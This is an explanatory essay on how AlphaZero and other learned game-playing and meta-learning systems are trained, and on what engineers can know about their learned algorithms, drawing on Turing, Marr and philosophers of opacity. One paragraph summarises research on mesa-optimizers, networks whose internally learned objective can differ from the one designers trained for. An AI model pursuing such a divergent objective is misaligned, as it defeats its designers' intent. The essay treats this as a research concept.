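# Learning algorithms and learned algorithms: what engineers know about a network that has taught itself to play a game

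## How a game-playing network is made

AlphaZero is a program that plays chess, Go and shogi (Japanese chess). DeepMind, a London artificial-intelligence company owned by Google's parent, Alphabet, presented it in December 2017. Its designers gave it the rules of each game but no human games to copy. It played more than twenty million games of each against itself and became stronger than the best programs of the day. In a 1,000-game chess match against Stockfish, the 2016 computer chess champion, it won 155 games, lost 6 and drew the rest. The peer-reviewed account is *A general reinforcement learning algorithm that masters chess, shogi, and Go* (Silver, Hubert and colleagues, *Science*, December 2018).

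Engineers wrote the procedure that trained AlphaZero, but the training produced the numbers that determine its moves. So it isn't obvious that the engineers know how it plays, and judging whether they do requires some knowledge of what happens during training.

### The network

A neural network is a long calculation made of simple, repeated steps. It starts from a list of numbers, here an encoding of the board. Each unit in the first layer multiplies these numbers by its own set of multipliers, called weights, adds up the products and passes on the sum, typically replacing a negative sum with zero. Each later layer does the same with the results of the layer before it. The weights stay fixed once training is over, but the intermediate results, called activations, change with every position. A unit with weights 0.5, −0.3 and −0.2 that receives the inputs 1, 0 and 1 has an activation of 0.3.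 With inputs 0, 1 and 1, the sum is −0.5, so the activation is 0.

People choose the network's architecture, which consists of the number of layers, which units feed which, and which units share weights. AlphaZero's architecture is convolutional, meaning that it uses one small set of weights to perform the same local calculation at every square of the board. Silver and colleagues point out that this suits Go, where the rules are the same all over the board, better than chess, where a pawn may advance two squares only from its starting rank and a queen can cross the whole board in a move. They still used it for all three games. The textbook *Learning to Play* (2026) gives the depth as 20 residual blocks. A residual block is a short stack of layers whose output the network adds to the stack's input.

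The earlier preprint by Silver, Hubert and colleagues (2017), *Mastering Chess and Shogi by Self-Play with a General Reinforcement Learning Algorithm*, describes the network's input and output. For chess, the input is 119 grids, each eight squares by eight. Fourteen of them describe one position: six show where the player's pawns, knights and other pieces stand, six do the same for the opponent, and two count repetitions. The program supplies these fourteen for each of the last eight positions, then adds seven more for details such as castling rights and whose turn it is, but none that mark weak pawns or an exposed king.

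The network outputs a policy and a value. The policy, written p, gives a probability for each move. The chess network has outputs for 4,672 moves, most of which are illegal in any given position, so the program sets the probabilities of illegal moves to zero and rescales the rest to sum to 1. The value, written v, is a forecast of the result on a scale from −1 (a loss for the player to move) to +1 (a win).

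Before training, the weights are random, so p and v are useless. A number called the seed fixes the random choices of a training run, including the starting weights. AlphaZero's playing strength did not depend much on the seed. Silver and colleagues found similar performance in all their independent runs, although networks that play equally well need not have similar weights.

### The training loop

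To improve the weights, the training procedure needs better answers than the network currently gives, and there is no teacher to supply them. AlphaZero's designers had the program generate these answers through self-play, playing both sides of each game.

Before each move in such a game, the program explicitly searches possible continuations using Monte Carlo tree search. The search builds a tree with the current position at the root and possible later positions as branches. During training, it makes 800 passes, or simulations, through the tree for every move. Each simulation starts at the root and follows moves already in the tree until it reaches a position the tree does not yet contain. The program then runs the network once on that position. It stores the policy p as a first guess about which moves from there deserve attention, and it uses the value v to update an average for each move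 on the path back to the root.

Which branch a pass follows depends on a formula that AlphaZero took over from its predecessor, the Go program AlphaGo Zero. Silver, Schrittwieser and colleagues, in *Mastering the Game of Go without Human Knowledge* (2017), give it as follows. At every position on the way down, the search takes the move with the highest Q + U, where Q is the average value found so far beneath that move, and

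U = k · P · √T / (1 + N).

P is the probability that the policy gave the move, N is the number of times the search has tried it, T is the total number of tries for all moves from that position, and k is a constant that sets how much the search explores. Take k = 1 and a position with 100 tries. Two moves both have P = 0.4, but the search has tried the first 60 times and the second 30 times. The bonus U is 0.066 for the first and 0.129 for the second, so between these two the search picks the second unless the first has an average result that is better by more than about 0.06. As the number of tries grows, the bonus matters less and the results matter more. A person wrote this rule, which contains nothing specific to chess. Chess enters the search through the rules of the game, which the search needs to work out what position a move leads to, and through the network's outputs.

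After the 800 simulations, the program counts how often the search tried each move at the root. If three legal moves were tried 560, 160 and 80 times, dividing by 800 gives the proportions 0.7, 0.2 and 0.1. These proportions are called π, which here is a label and not the number. In training, the program picks its move at random with these probabilities. It also mixes some noise into the policy at the root, so that the games differ and unlikely moves get tried. In serious matches, it plays the move that the search tried most often.

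The game continues like this to the end, where the rules of chess determine the result z, which is +1 for a win, 0 for a draw and −1 for a loss. The program then stores every position of the game with the π that the search produced there and the z that the player to move eventually got. The result z is a crude label for a single position. If White blunders a rook on move 20 but still wins because Black blunders a queen on move 30, White's position after losing the rook is still labelled a win. Such accidents average out only over a great many games.

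The program then draws a batch of 4,096 stored positions and uses them to adjust the weights. AlphaZero's training consisted of 700,000 such steps, or about 2.9 billion positions counting repeats. For chess, training took about nine hours and 44 million games, with 5,000 specialised processors playing the games and 16 adjusting the weights.

The next round of self-play uses the new weights immediately. In the earlier AlphaGo Zero, a new version of the network first had to beat the current one in more than 55% of 400 trial games before it could generate games. According to *Artificial Intelligence Learns to Learn Entirely on Its Own*, an article in Quanta Magazine, the new idea in AlphaGo Zero was to use the outcome of each tree search to improve the estimates with which the next search began. Earlier versions of AlphaGo used the search only to choose a move.

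The training loop improves the network because the search usually picks much better moves than the policy alone. Training pushes the network to produce in one calculation what the search needed hundreds to find, so the next search starts from a better guess and gets further. Even at the end of training, the search still adds a lot. Silver and colleagues took the final network from AlphaGo Zero's longest run, 40 days, and had it play Go without any search, choosing its most probable move. It reached a rating of 3,055 on the Elo scale, on which a lead of 200 points means winning about three games in four. With the search switched on, the same network reached 5,185. Its rating without search was just under the 3,144 of AlphaGo Fan, the version of AlphaGo that had defeated the European champion in 2015 with a search of its own. The weights alone therefore contain a strong Go player of some kind,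 and combining them with a search procedure that anyone can read produces a far stronger one.

### The loss, and one update worked through

What does it mean to adjust the weights? The program needs a single number for how far the network's outputs are from the stored answers. This number is the loss, and the objective of the training is to make it small. For one position AlphaZero's loss is

l = (z − v)² − π · log p + c‖θ‖².

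The first term is the square of the difference between the game's result, z, and the forecast, v. The second compares the search's proportions, π, with the policy, p. It is calculated by multiplying each move's entry in π by the natural logarithm of its entry in p, adding up the products, and reversing the sign. The result is smallest when p equals π. In the last term, θ (theta) stands for all the network's weights, ‖θ‖² is the sum of their squares, and c is a small constant, 0.0001 in AlphaGo Zero. This term penalizes large weights, which makes the network less likely to fit chance features of particular games.

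In the earlier position with three legal moves, the search gave π = (0.7, 0.2, 0.1), while the network's policy had been p = (0.4, 0.4, 0.2). The player to move won, so z = 1, but the network had forecast v = 0.2. The forecast contributes (1 − 0.2)² = 0.64 to the loss. The policy contributes −(0.7 · log 0.4 + 0.2 · log 0.4 + 0.1 · log 0.2), which is 0.99. Without the penalty on the weights, the loss is about 1.63.

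The training procedure reduces the loss by gradient descent. The gradient is a list of slopes, one for each number that can be changed, and each slope is how steeply the loss rises if that number goes up a little. Descent means moving every number a short way against its slope. To produce its policy, the network computes a raw score for each move, then turns the scores into probabilities by raising e to the power of each score and dividing by the total. The slopes of the policy term with respect to the three scores are then p − π, which here is (−0.3, 0.2, 0.1). The first slope is negative, so the first move's score goes up, and the other two go down. If one could shift the scores themselves by exactly these amounts, the policy would change from (0.4, 0.4, 0.2) to about (0.52, 0.31, 0.17), and the policy's share of the loss would fall from 0.99 to 0.87. Its minimum is 0.80, at p = π. The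 slope for the forecast is −2(z − v) = −1.6, so descent moves v up towards 1.

Training changes the scores only by changing the weights that produce them. The program works backwards through the layers to find the slope of the loss for each weight, averages the slopes over the 4,096 positions in the batch, and shifts every weight by a small multiple of its average. For AlphaZero this multiple, called the learning rate, began at 0.2 and fell in three stages to 0.0002. Because every position uses the same weights, a change that corrects the output for one position disturbs it for others. After 700,000 steps, the network retains whatever worked tolerably well across all the games.

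AlphaZero's training has no place to record why the search favored a move. The first move may have received its 560 visits because it won a knight, sheltered the king, or prepared an endgame forty moves away, or because the network misjudged a position further down the tree. The update is −0.3, 0.2, 0.1 in every case.

### What people wrote and what training set

For AlphaZero, people wrote the rules of the games, the encoding of board and moves, the architecture, the search and the loss, and they picked settings such as the learning rate. Training set only the weights. In the preprint, Silver and colleagues list where the system used knowledge of a particular game. Apart from the rules and the encoding, these uses are minor: the noise at the root of the search depends on how many legal moves the game typically offers, and overlong games of chess and shogi count as draws.

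Much of a network's ability is in its weights. DeepMind ran nearly the same program three times, once for each game, and got three networks that could not usefully play one another's games. *Learning to Play* notes that a network trained for chess cannot play Go well. No one specified what the networks would learn or in what order. Three hours into its training, AlphaGo Zero was capturing stones greedily, much as human beginners do. By 19 hours, its games showed the basics of influence and territory. It learned ladders, long capturing sequences that human players are taught in their first lessons, surprisingly late. Silver and colleagues found this order by looking at the games, and could not have found it by reading the training program, which makes no reference to ladders.

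Deep Blue, the IBM machine that beat the world chess champion Garry Kasparov in 1997, also combined a search with a way of judging positions, but people had largely designed the judging. Its chips recognised about 8,000 patterns on the board, each with a value, and the evaluation of a position was essentially the sum of those values. One table, for example, valued rooks on files (the columns of the board) according to whether an enemy pawn stood on the file, how well the opponent had blocked it, whether the player's own pawns were in the way, how many rooks stood there and how near the file was to the centre. If a pawn in front of the rook could capture an enemy pawn, and so might soon leave the file, the rook received about half the credit for an open file. This refinement proved critical in the second game against Kasparov.

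Deep Blue's designers had some automatic help. One tool searched for features whose exact values hardly seemed to matter, so that people could re-examine them. Another compared the hand-set values for the pawns sheltering the king with training examples and showed that they were systematically too low, so the team raised them before the 1997 match. But the numbers it corrected already had a meaning, because a person had decided to measure the king's shelter.

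| Part of the player | Deep Blue | AlphaZero (chess) |
|---|---|---|
| Search | People: alpha-beta search, which skips lines that cannot affect the choice; about 200 million positions a second | People: Monte Carlo tree search; about 60,000 positions a second |
| What to look for in a position | People: some 8,000 patterns | Training |
| How much each thing counts | People, with two automatic tools | Training |
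| Openings | People: a book of about 4,000 positions, plus statistics from 700,000 games | No book; the network and the search |
| Endgames | Databases of solved positions with up to five pieces, and some with six | No database; the network and the search |

An engineer who wanted to know why Deep Blue rated a position highly could look up which patterns it had detected and what each was worth, though that might not amount to understanding its play. AlphaZero's owners can likewise print every one of its weights, but nobody gave any of them a meaning when it was set.

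Researchers have two basic tools for learning more about a trained network, and they have used both on Leela Chess Zero, an open-source program that follows AlphaZero's method. A probe is a small model trained to read one piece of information, such as whether the king is in check, from the network's activations. An intervention is a deliberate change to the activations or weights, made to test whether the network's behaviour changes as a hypothesis about its workings predicts. A successful probe shows only that the information is present in the activations, so researchers need an intervention to find out whether the network uses it.

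## The learning algorithm and the learned algorithm

Near the end of *Computing Machinery and Intelligence*, the 1950 article that introduced what people now call the Turing test, the British mathematician Alan Turing argued that a machine can learn even though its rules of operation never change. He acknowledged that this seems paradoxical, because if the rules describe completely how the machine will react, whatever happens to it, then nothing that happens to it can alter them. He answered that the rules that change in learning are "of a rather less pretentious kind, claiming only an ephemeral validity", and he suggested a parallel with the Constitution of the United States. The Constitution sets out how Congress makes a law, and Congress can pass and repeal laws every year without altering that procedure.

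In AlphaZero, the training program corresponds to the Constitution. Training changed only the weights, not the program's text. A weight can be called a rule because a digital computer, as Turing explained earlier in the article, keeps its table of instructions in the same store as its other numbers, so whether a number counts as data or as an instruction depends on which program uses it. The program that carries out gradient descent adjusts a weight as a quantity, while the program that runs the network uses it as part of the recipe for turning a board into a move.

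Turing also wrote that the teacher of a learning machine will often be "very largely ignorant of quite what is going on inside", though still able to predict the pupil's behaviour to some extent. In ordinary computing, by contrast, the programmer aims to have a clear mental picture of the machine's state at every moment. Turing expected the teacher's ignorance to be greatest late in the education of a machine developed from a well-tried design. He thought people could also be ignorant of how they do things. Sterrett, in *Turing and the Integration of Human and Machine Intelligence*, points to a remark in Turing's 1948 report on intelligent machinery that people with long experience learn to apply very complicated rules, such as those for irregular verbs, without being able to state them.

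### What each one takes in and gives out

A learning algorithm takes experience and a seed and returns weights. A learned algorithm takes a position and returns a move. If D is the experience, s the seed, θ the weights, x a position and m a move, then

θ = L(D, s) and m = A(x; θ).

The learning algorithm produces the learned algorithm by training on data. In self-play, that data is not fixed in advance, because the learning algorithm generates it as it runs. AlphaZero's engineers ran the learning algorithm once for chess, while the learned algorithm runs every time somebody wants a move. Engineers wrote the learning algorithm and can recite it, but nobody writes the learned algorithm.

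We can describe A at the three levels that David Marr, a British neuroscientist, set out in his 1982 book *Vision* for explaining any device that processes information. The computational level covers what the device computes and why that is the right thing to compute. The algorithmic level covers how the device represents its inputs and outputs and the steps it takes to get from one to the other. The implementation level covers the physical parts that carry out those steps. Marr's example was a cash register. It computes sums because adding is the right way to combine the prices of separate goods. It may add ordinary digits from right to left, carrying as it goes, and it may use either toothed wheels or transistors to do so.

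For a chess network, the computational level is the mapping from positions to moves and its purpose, which is to win. The implementation level is the chips. The learned algorithm belongs to the level between them. The weights don't fit neatly into this scheme, because they are not hardware but are far more detailed than what is normally called a description of a procedure.

The weights and the architecture together specify every multiplication and addition, so "nobody knows how it works" is false if it means that nobody can list the steps. But many different sets of weights carry out the same procedure, so a list of the weights includes a lot of detail that makes no difference to play. This is a reason to distinguish the weights from the learned algorithm. Suppose the unit from the previous section, whose three weights gave it an activation of 0.3, feeds a unit in the next layer that multiplies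 this activation by 0.8 and so receives 0.24. If the three weights are doubled and the 0.8 is halved, the next unit still receives 0.24, and what it receives for any other inputs is unchanged too. Swapping two units in a layer, along with all their connections, also changes nothing, and ten units have 3,628,800 possible orders.

The input-output function has the opposite fault of leaving out the procedure. In one game, two players take turns removing one, two or three counters from a pile, and whoever removes the last one wins. A program can play this by search. It starts from the empty pile, which is lost for the player to move, and works upwards, marking a pile as won if some move leads to a lost pile and as lost if none does. Among piles of one to eight counters, only four and eight are lost. The program then moves to a lost pile if it can and takes one counter if it can't. A different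 program divides the number of counters by four and takes the remainder, or one counter if there is no remainder. With seven counters, both programs take three. They make the same move for every pile, so nobody could tell them apart by watching their moves.

Someone who can open up the programs can tell them apart at once. If the search program's mark for a pile of four is changed from lost to won and the program continues from there, it marks five as lost and takes two counters from a pile of seven. The dividing program has no such mark to change. The two programs would also behave differently under different rules. If players may take one, three or four counters, the search program needs only the new list of moves, while the dividing program tries to take two from a pile of six, which is illegal. Similarly, researchers have found two different algorithms in trained networks that learned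 the same kind of clock-face addition.

Even a short program can be hard to work out from its behaviour. Turing set up a program on the Manchester computer that used only 1,000 units of storage and answered any sixteen-figure number with another. He defied anyone to learn enough from its replies to predict its reply to a number they hadn't tried. The difficulty was that they could see only the replies, while Turing could read the program.

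A strategy, which is a looser concept still, is a pattern in a player's moves, such as taking the centre square whenever it is free. AlphaGo Zero's early greedy captures were a strategy in this sense. An observer could see this pattern in the games without learning anything definite about the calculation that produced it.

### A learner made of matchboxes

Turing had taught a few things to a simple machine of his own by reward and punishment, but he thought his method too unorthodox for the experiment to count as a real success. Donald Michie's *Experiments on the mechanization of game-learning* (1963) described a machine he called MENACE, built from matchboxes and coloured beads, which learned noughts and crosses (tic-tac-toe) in a similar way. MENACE always moved first, and each box stood for one position it could meet, with rotations and reflections counted as the same. Michie gave 287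 positions, while the University of Göttingen's *MENACE*, a short account of the machine, gives about 304 boxes.

To get a move, the operator finds the box for the current position, shakes it and tilts it forwards. Each bead's colour stands for a square, and the first bead to reach a V-shaped partition at the front decides the move. By symmetry there are only three different opening moves, and the opening box starts with four beads for each: white for a corner, lilac for the middle of a side and gold for the centre. After the game, the operator adjusts every box used in it. In MENACE's first tournament, the operator added three extra beads of the colour drawn after a win, added one after a draw, and removed the drawn bead after a defeat.

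Suppose the machine opens in the centre.

| Opening box | White | Lilac | Gold | Chance of opening in the centre |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Before the game | 4 | 4 | 4 | 4/12 = 0.33 |
| After a win | 4 | 4 | 7 | 7/15 = 0.47 |
| After a draw | 4 | 4 | 5 | 5/13 = 0.38 |
| After a defeat | 4 | 4 | 3 | 3/11 = 0.27 |

Each result changes the odds more in later boxes, because Michie put fewer beads in them. A box for the machine's fourth move starts with one bead of each colour. If three different squares are open, a win raises the chance of repeating the move from 0.33 to 0.67, and a defeat removes that move's only bead, so the machine never makes that move again. Michie wanted this because he thought the most recent choices were probably the most responsible for the result.

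The bead rule is the learning algorithm, and the bead counts correspond to the weights. Before the first game, Michie fixed the procedure for choosing a move, which is to find the box, shake it and play the colour that comes out. Training settled only the counts. Each count also had a fixed meaning from the start, how strongly the machine favours one move in one position, and anyone can open a box and check it. So learning from experience doesn't by itself make a machine's play unreadable. AlphaZero is harder to read because chess has far too many positions for each to have its own box. All of them have to share the same weights, and training determines what those weights stand for.

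MENACE's table is readable, but it doesn't provide everything one might want from an explanation. The machine has no rule such as "block two in a row", so even a complete inspection wouldn't find one. It has separate boxes for the positions in which blocking is right, and after enough games the beads in those boxes may make blocking more likely. The beads also don't show why a move did well.

Michie also had a computer play the game against itself, using odds instead of beads. In two trial runs, a learning player faced an opponent that moved at random, but it didn't learn to play infallibly in either. Michie blamed reinforcements so strong that the program settled on moves too early. A list of its odds would show exactly which positions it still misplayed. In *Experiments on the Mechanization of Game-learning*, the second part of the same study, Michie (1982) wrote that machine learning should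 also aim for information that is intelligible to the user, as well as information that is more accurate or cheaper to deliver.

### A network inside a hand-written search

Unlike MENACE, AlphaZero uses a search. People wrote the search, but it relies on a trained network, and it isn't obvious which of the two is responsible for the chosen move.

A much simpler search makes the division easier to see. The program tries each legal move, runs the network on the resulting position, and chooses the move that gives the opponent the lowest forecast. If the forecasts for three legal moves are 0.1, −0.4 and 0.3, it plays the second. People wrote the instruction to choose the lowest forecast, and training produced the −0.4. If a different network gave 0.1, 0.2 and −0.3, the same instruction would pick the third move. If the program looked two moves ahead with the original network, it might pick the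 first. The choice of move can't be divided into a part made by the engineers and a part made by training, because changing either the instruction or the network can change the whole result.

We can divide the explanation, though, between the search and the network. The program played the second move because the network rated the resulting position worst for the opponent. That fully explains the search's part in the choice, but the search code doesn't explain why the network rated the position at −0.4. An engineer could log every step of AlphaZero's much larger search and understand all of it except why the network produced the numbers it did.

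By the definitions above, the learned algorithm covers only what happens inside the network. "AlphaZero works by tree search" correctly describes the program, but it doesn't describe the learned algorithm. The network may rely on heuristics or do some look-ahead of its own, and we can't tell which from the fact that the program runs a hand-written search around it.

### Learned algorithms that learn

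So far, the learning algorithm has changed the weights and the learned algorithm has only used them. This distinction is less clear in some trained systems, because they have learned a way of learning.

If an agent faces two slot machines, one of which pays out more often, and gets a new pair every hundred pulls, its designers could retrain its network for each pair. RL², a method from 2016, avoids this with a recurrent network, which carries some of its activations over from one step to the next. Designers train the network on many pairs to earn as much as possible over each whole run, and then fix the weights. On a new pair, the agent can still try both machines and settle on the better one, because its activations carry information about what has paid out. Researchers call this meta-reinforcement learning. The definition of a learned algorithm is slightly too narrow for this case, because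 the algorithm here takes a whole history and returns an action. *Discovering Reinforcement Learning Algorithms* (Oh et al., 2020) points out that RL² and similar methods have no clear separation between the agent and the algorithm.

People wrote the outer learning algorithm of RL², but they did not write the inner one and have no written version of it to consult. *Predictive Coding Enhances Meta-RL To Achieve Interpretable Bayes-Optimal Belief Representation* (2025) uses RL² as its "black-box" baseline. Its alternative trains a separate part of the agent to predict the next observation and reward, and bases the policy on that part's summary of the situation. The designers therefore decide before training what some of the agent's internal numbers are for.

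Language models, which are networks trained to continue text, do something comparable. Given a few worked examples of an unfamiliar task in their input, they will often handle the next case correctly, with no change to their weights. This is called in-context learning. Researchers have some idea of what the inner procedure can be in small networks. *Transformers Learn In-Context by Gradient Descent*, a 2023 paper by Johannes von Oswald and colleagues, showed how one layer could carry out a step of gradient descent on the examples in its input, and found that small networks trained on simple regression problems behaved very similarly. These results are far from showing that a large language model does the same with ordinary text.

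In their 2019 paper *Risks from Learned Optimization in Advanced Machine Learning Systems*, Evan Hubinger and colleagues call a system an optimizer if it searches through possible outputs or plans for those that score well on an objective represented inside the system. If a training process such as gradient descent produces a network that is itself an optimizer, they call the network a mesa-optimizer. The designers choose the training objective, but the network's internal objective results from training and may be different. For example, if every maze in training had a green exit, a network might end up searching for routes to green things.

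A mesa-optimizer doesn't have to learn anything. A network that compared continuations internally before choosing a chess move could qualify even if it carried nothing over to the next move. An agent at the slot machines might improve without being a mesa-optimizer, by repeating whatever paid last, with no objective represented anywhere. AlphaZero's tree search doesn't make its network a mesa-optimizer, because people wrote the search. The definition concerns a network's internal computation, so good play alone doesn't show that a network meets it, just as good play could not separate the two programs in the counters game.

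RL² agents and language models store what they pick up in their activations. Other researchers have trained networks to do the learning algorithm's job of changing another network's weights. The best-known result is DiscoRL, which Oh, Kemaev and colleagues at Google DeepMind described in *Discovering State-of-the-art Reinforcement Learning Algorithms* (*Nature*, 2025). In DiscoRL, an agent's network outputs a policy and some additional predictions with no assigned meaning. A second network, the meta-network, takes in the agent's outputs and rewards and produces targets, and the agent's weights are updated to move its outputs towards them. The designers train a large population of agents this way, each in its own environment, and measure how well they perform. They then trace the effect back through the agents' updates to work out how to change the meta-network so that the agents do better.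 The meta-network starts out random, so its targets are useless at first. After this process its weights stay fixed, and it can train new agents in games that were not part of its own training.

| System | What people wrote | What training set | What changes in use |
|---|---|---|---|
| MENACE | Bead rule and the draw from the box | Bead counts | Bead counts, if learning continues |
| AlphaZero | Loss, weight updates and search | The network's weights | Search tree and activations |
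| RL² agent | The outer learning algorithm | A recurrent network's weights | Activations carried from step to step |
| DiscoRL | The procedure that improves the meta-network | The meta-network's weights | The new agent's weights and the rule's internal state |

DiscoRL complicates the claim that engineers know the learning algorithm even when they don't know the learned one. As Oh and colleagues say, researchers can write traditional reinforcement learning rules as equations, but DiscoRL uses a neural network to represent its rule. For an agent that DiscoRL trains, both L and A are products of training. People wrote only the outermost layer, the procedure that trains L, and Turing's unchanging rules are now found only in that layer.

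The rule's creators had already studied the workings of an earlier, simpler discovered rule, the Learned Policy Gradient (LPG). LPG agents output 30 numbers with no assigned meaning. In 2020, Oh and colleagues held an agent's policy fixed in a small grid world and let the rule update only those numbers. Some grew large around squares that held rewards, and the high values spread to neighbouring squares, much as the true expected future reward does. A small network trained to estimate that expected reward from the 30 numbers was almost as accurate on new grids as a standard hand-written method. This probe showed only that the information was present. A version of LPG that used ordinary hand-written value estimates instead of the 30 numbers performed much worse, which gave some reason to think that the information mattered.

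Temporal-difference learning, the standard hand-written method, has a proof for simple cases that its estimates converge on the expected reward. Oh and colleagues could not prove that LPG's predictions converge, and they acknowledged that the predictions could in principle cycle or diverge. When they tested this on 128 grid worlds, they found that pairs of different random starting predictions ended up almost identical on average.

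The engineers did know some properties with certainty, because they had built them in. LPG never receives the agent's observations or the names of its actions, so its updates cannot depend directly on what a game looks like. *Discovering Update Rules for Opponent Shaping in General-Sum Games* (2026) builds in a similar property for repeated two-player games, where a frozen learned rule adjusts a player's weights after every match. The program applies the rule twice, the second time with the two actions relabelled, and averages the results, so the names of the actions cannot affect the update.

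Oh and colleagues report that DiscoRL's invented predictions capture features of events some way ahead, including large rewards and how evenly the agent will spread its probabilities over its actions. The finding shows what information some of these predictions carry, which is part of a description at Marr's algorithmic level, but it doesn't show how the rule turns them into updates.

People have also had to find out by trial where the learned rule works well. DeepMind released the weights of Disco103, the version trained on 103 environments. In *GREMLIN*, Gaspard (2026) compared it with DQN, an older rule designed by hand, on six tasks with five agents each. Disco103 trailed on four. It averaged 1.55 points on Breakout to DQN's 9.18, but 874 on Qbert to DQN's 409. Gaspard used small networks and far less experience than DeepMind had, so the scores don't overturn the original results. They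 do show that users can't tell from the published weights which problems the rule suits.

Disco103 also has an internal state that builds up over an agent's training. Luo's preprint, *Self-discovering RL in the Era of Experience* (2026), notes that the original analysis dealt with the earlier version, Disco57, and did not examine how Disco103 uses this accumulated history. Luo tested the state's role in Catch, a simple game of catching a falling object, with rewards multiplied by factors from a thousandth to a thousand. With its state intact, the rule trained capable agents over the whole range. When Luo reset the state to zero after every update, the rule did so only for factors from one to a thousand, so the state helps it cope with very small rewards.

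Luo then trained new agents on the smallest rewards, starting the rule with a state taken from training on the largest rewards. On a scale where 1 is ideal play, the agents scored 0.53 when the state could keep changing and 0.02 when Luo kept restoring the transplanted values. With a state from training on equally small rewards, agents scored about 0.9 either way. These experiments show that the state matters and when it does harm, but they do not yet give a procedure that someone could write down and run in place of the rule.

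*How Should We Meta-Learn Reinforcement Learning Algorithms?*, a 2025 comparison of several methods, calls learned rules in the form of neural networks "almost completely uninterpretable". Researchers can instead distil such a network into a formula, or have a language model propose a rule as code, and the paper rates the results of both as highly interpretable. However, distillation into formulas failed when the rule had more than a few inputs, and the neural networks scaled best.

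## What it means to know how a system works

DeepMind's researchers can say how they produced the DiscoRL rule, run it on a new game and print every one of its weights. Nobody has yet written down the procedure by which it turns an agent's experience into an update. Whether the researchers know how the rule works depends on what "know" means. Someone who knows how a game-playing system works may be able to do any of the following:

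- say how people made it
- trace every arithmetic step from a position to a move
- predict its moves
- describe its procedure compactly
- say which features of the game it responds to
- change its behaviour as intended

A person can have some of these abilities without the others, even with a tiny program. In the game from the previous section, two players take turns removing one, two or three counters from a pile, and whoever takes the last one wins. Suppose a program has learned the game by trial and error and now holds the list 1, 2, 3, 1, 1, 2, 3, 1, which gives the number of counters it takes from piles of one to eight. Its owner can say where the list came from, trace the calculation, which is a single look-up, and predict every move. The owner also knows that the program responds only to the size of the pile. Somebody could do all this without noticing that the program leaves a multiple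 of four whenever it can.

Noticing the pattern gives the owner a compact procedure for finding answers that the list doesn't contain, such as what to do with a pile of 30 (take two). It also gives the owner better control over the program. The owner can make the program lose from a pile of seven just by changing the seventh number, but has to know why the numbers are what they are to make it play well under a new rule that lets players take up to four counters.

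### The six abilities and AlphaZero

AlphaZero's engineers know fully how they made it. They can also trace its arithmetic, but only with a computer. Each of the network's 20 residual blocks has two layers, and each layer computes 256 numbers for every square of the board from the 256 numbers at that square and at each of its neighbours. That takes more than a billion multiplications for each position. A person doing one multiplication every second without a break would need about forty years. During training, the search evaluated up to 800 positions this way for every move.

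Engineers can predict a program's moves by running a second copy of it, but this only repeats the calculation. Predicting every move of a very strong player in any other way is too much to ask, because anyone who could always name AlphaZero's next move could play as well as AlphaZero by making that move. The engineers' failure to foresee its moves is therefore poor evidence that they don't understand it. It is fairer to ask them for partial predictions, such as how it will respond to an unusual type of opening.

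A compact description of the procedure has to be short enough for a person to follow and complete enough to produce the moves. "It plays the move that gives the best winning chances" is short, but it doesn't explain how to find that move. The network's weights fully specify how to find it, but nobody can follow them. There is no agreed standard for how short a description must be to count as compact, and a shorter description will often be less exact.

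Knowing which features a network responds to is a more limited kind of knowledge. An engineer might discover that a chess network's forecast falls when the pawns in front of the king disappear, without knowing how the network weighs this against everything else on the board. Controlling a network can require even less understanding. People bred faster horses long before anyone knew about genes, and engineers can usually change what a network does by training it further with a different objective. Changing one part of its play without affecting the rest is harder, because the network uses the same weights for every position.

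### What philosophers mean by opacity

Philosophers of science discuss these matters as problems of opacity, and much of the discussion began with computer simulations. In *The philosophical novelty of computer simulation methods*, Humphreys (2009) calls a process epistemically opaque to a person at a given time if the person does not then know all the elements of the process that matter for knowledge. The process is essentially opaque if the person's nature makes it impossible to know them all.

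The definition leaves open which elements are relevant. As Humphreys points out, one mathematician may need to see a step in a proof that another considers too trivial to include. With a chess program, the relevant elements depend on which of the six abilities a person wants. An engineer looking for a faulty chip needs the arithmetic, but a player hoping to learn from the program doesn't, so the same network can be opaque to the player and not to the engineer.

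Humphreys considered most computer simulations essentially opaque because their computations are too fast and too complex for any person or group to reproduce or understand. In *Transparency in Complex Computational Systems* (2020), Creel replies that speed doesn't make a computation opaque. A computer does even a simple sum too fast for anyone to follow, but people can read the log afterwards. The size of a program is an obstacle because checking a large one line by line could take longer than a lifetime, and checking AlphaZero's network would take nearly that long. Even someone who finished the check might not understand how the steps work together, or how much each contributes to the result.

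Humphreys quotes the physicist Steven Weinberg on a similar difficulty. Weinberg said that a computer following every molecule in a glass of water would produce a mountain of tape, and asked how anyone would recognise the water's turbulence or temperature in it. A full trace of AlphaZero's network would also be a huge record, with nothing to mark which numbers, if any, represent an exposed king.

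Creel divides transparency into three kinds. Functional transparency is knowing which algorithm a program carries out. In the list above, this is being able to describe the procedure. Structural transparency is knowing how the code carries out that algorithm. For a network, this would mean knowing which weights carry out which parts of the algorithm, so it connects the trace with the procedure. Run transparency is knowing what happened in a particular run, including what the hardware did and what data went in.

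Having one kind of transparency doesn't guarantee the others. In one of Creel's examples, scientists used two standard cosmology software packages to calculate the same model, and comparing the results exposed coding errors that the field had not known about. The scientists had known which algorithm they wanted, but not what the code was doing. In another example, cosmic rays flip bits in the computers of balloon-borne telescopes. The algorithm and the code may both be faultless, and only a record of that particular run will reveal the problem.

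Creel, too, separates the learning algorithm from the learned one, and concludes that a trained network lacks functional transparency because we don't know how the learned algorithm arrives at its answers. *Deep Learning Opacity in Scientific Discovery* (2022) finds that such a network also lacks structural transparency, because it isn't clear how the weights implement whatever algorithm it has learned.

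According to *Epistemic Control and the Normativity of Machine Learning-Based Science* (2026), Humphreys later proposed a different term for neural networks, representational opacity, which he used in 2021 and which concerns how a network represents the thing it deals with. The paper adds that opacity can also arise because training takes over decisions that people used to make. Deep Blue's designers decided to measure the shelter around the king, and they could say why. If AlphaZero's training produced something that does the same job, it did so without anyone making a decision that they could later be asked about.

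In *How Complexity Contributes to Learning Opacity in Machine Learning* (2026), Stein and Raidl distinguish prediction opacity, which is not knowing what patterns a trained network has encoded, from learning opacity, which is not understanding how its weights develop during training. They discuss an earlier account by the philosopher Florian Boge, who argued in 2022 that opacity in deep learning has two dimensions: how the network learns and what it has learned. He considered them independent because researchers can investigate each one separately.

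In one of Boge's examples, physicists trained a network to tell signs of a hypothetical new particle from ordinary collisions. They then adjusted the data so that the particle's mass carried no information, and looked at how much worse the network did. For one version of the particle, the network could no longer tell its signs from ordinary collisions, so it must have relied on the mass. For another version, it was reduced to guessing only when the physicists also removed information about the directions in which particles flew off. The physicists learned which features the network used without studying how training had led it to use them. They did not learn how it combined those features, so Boge's "what" covers less than a description of the learned algorithm.

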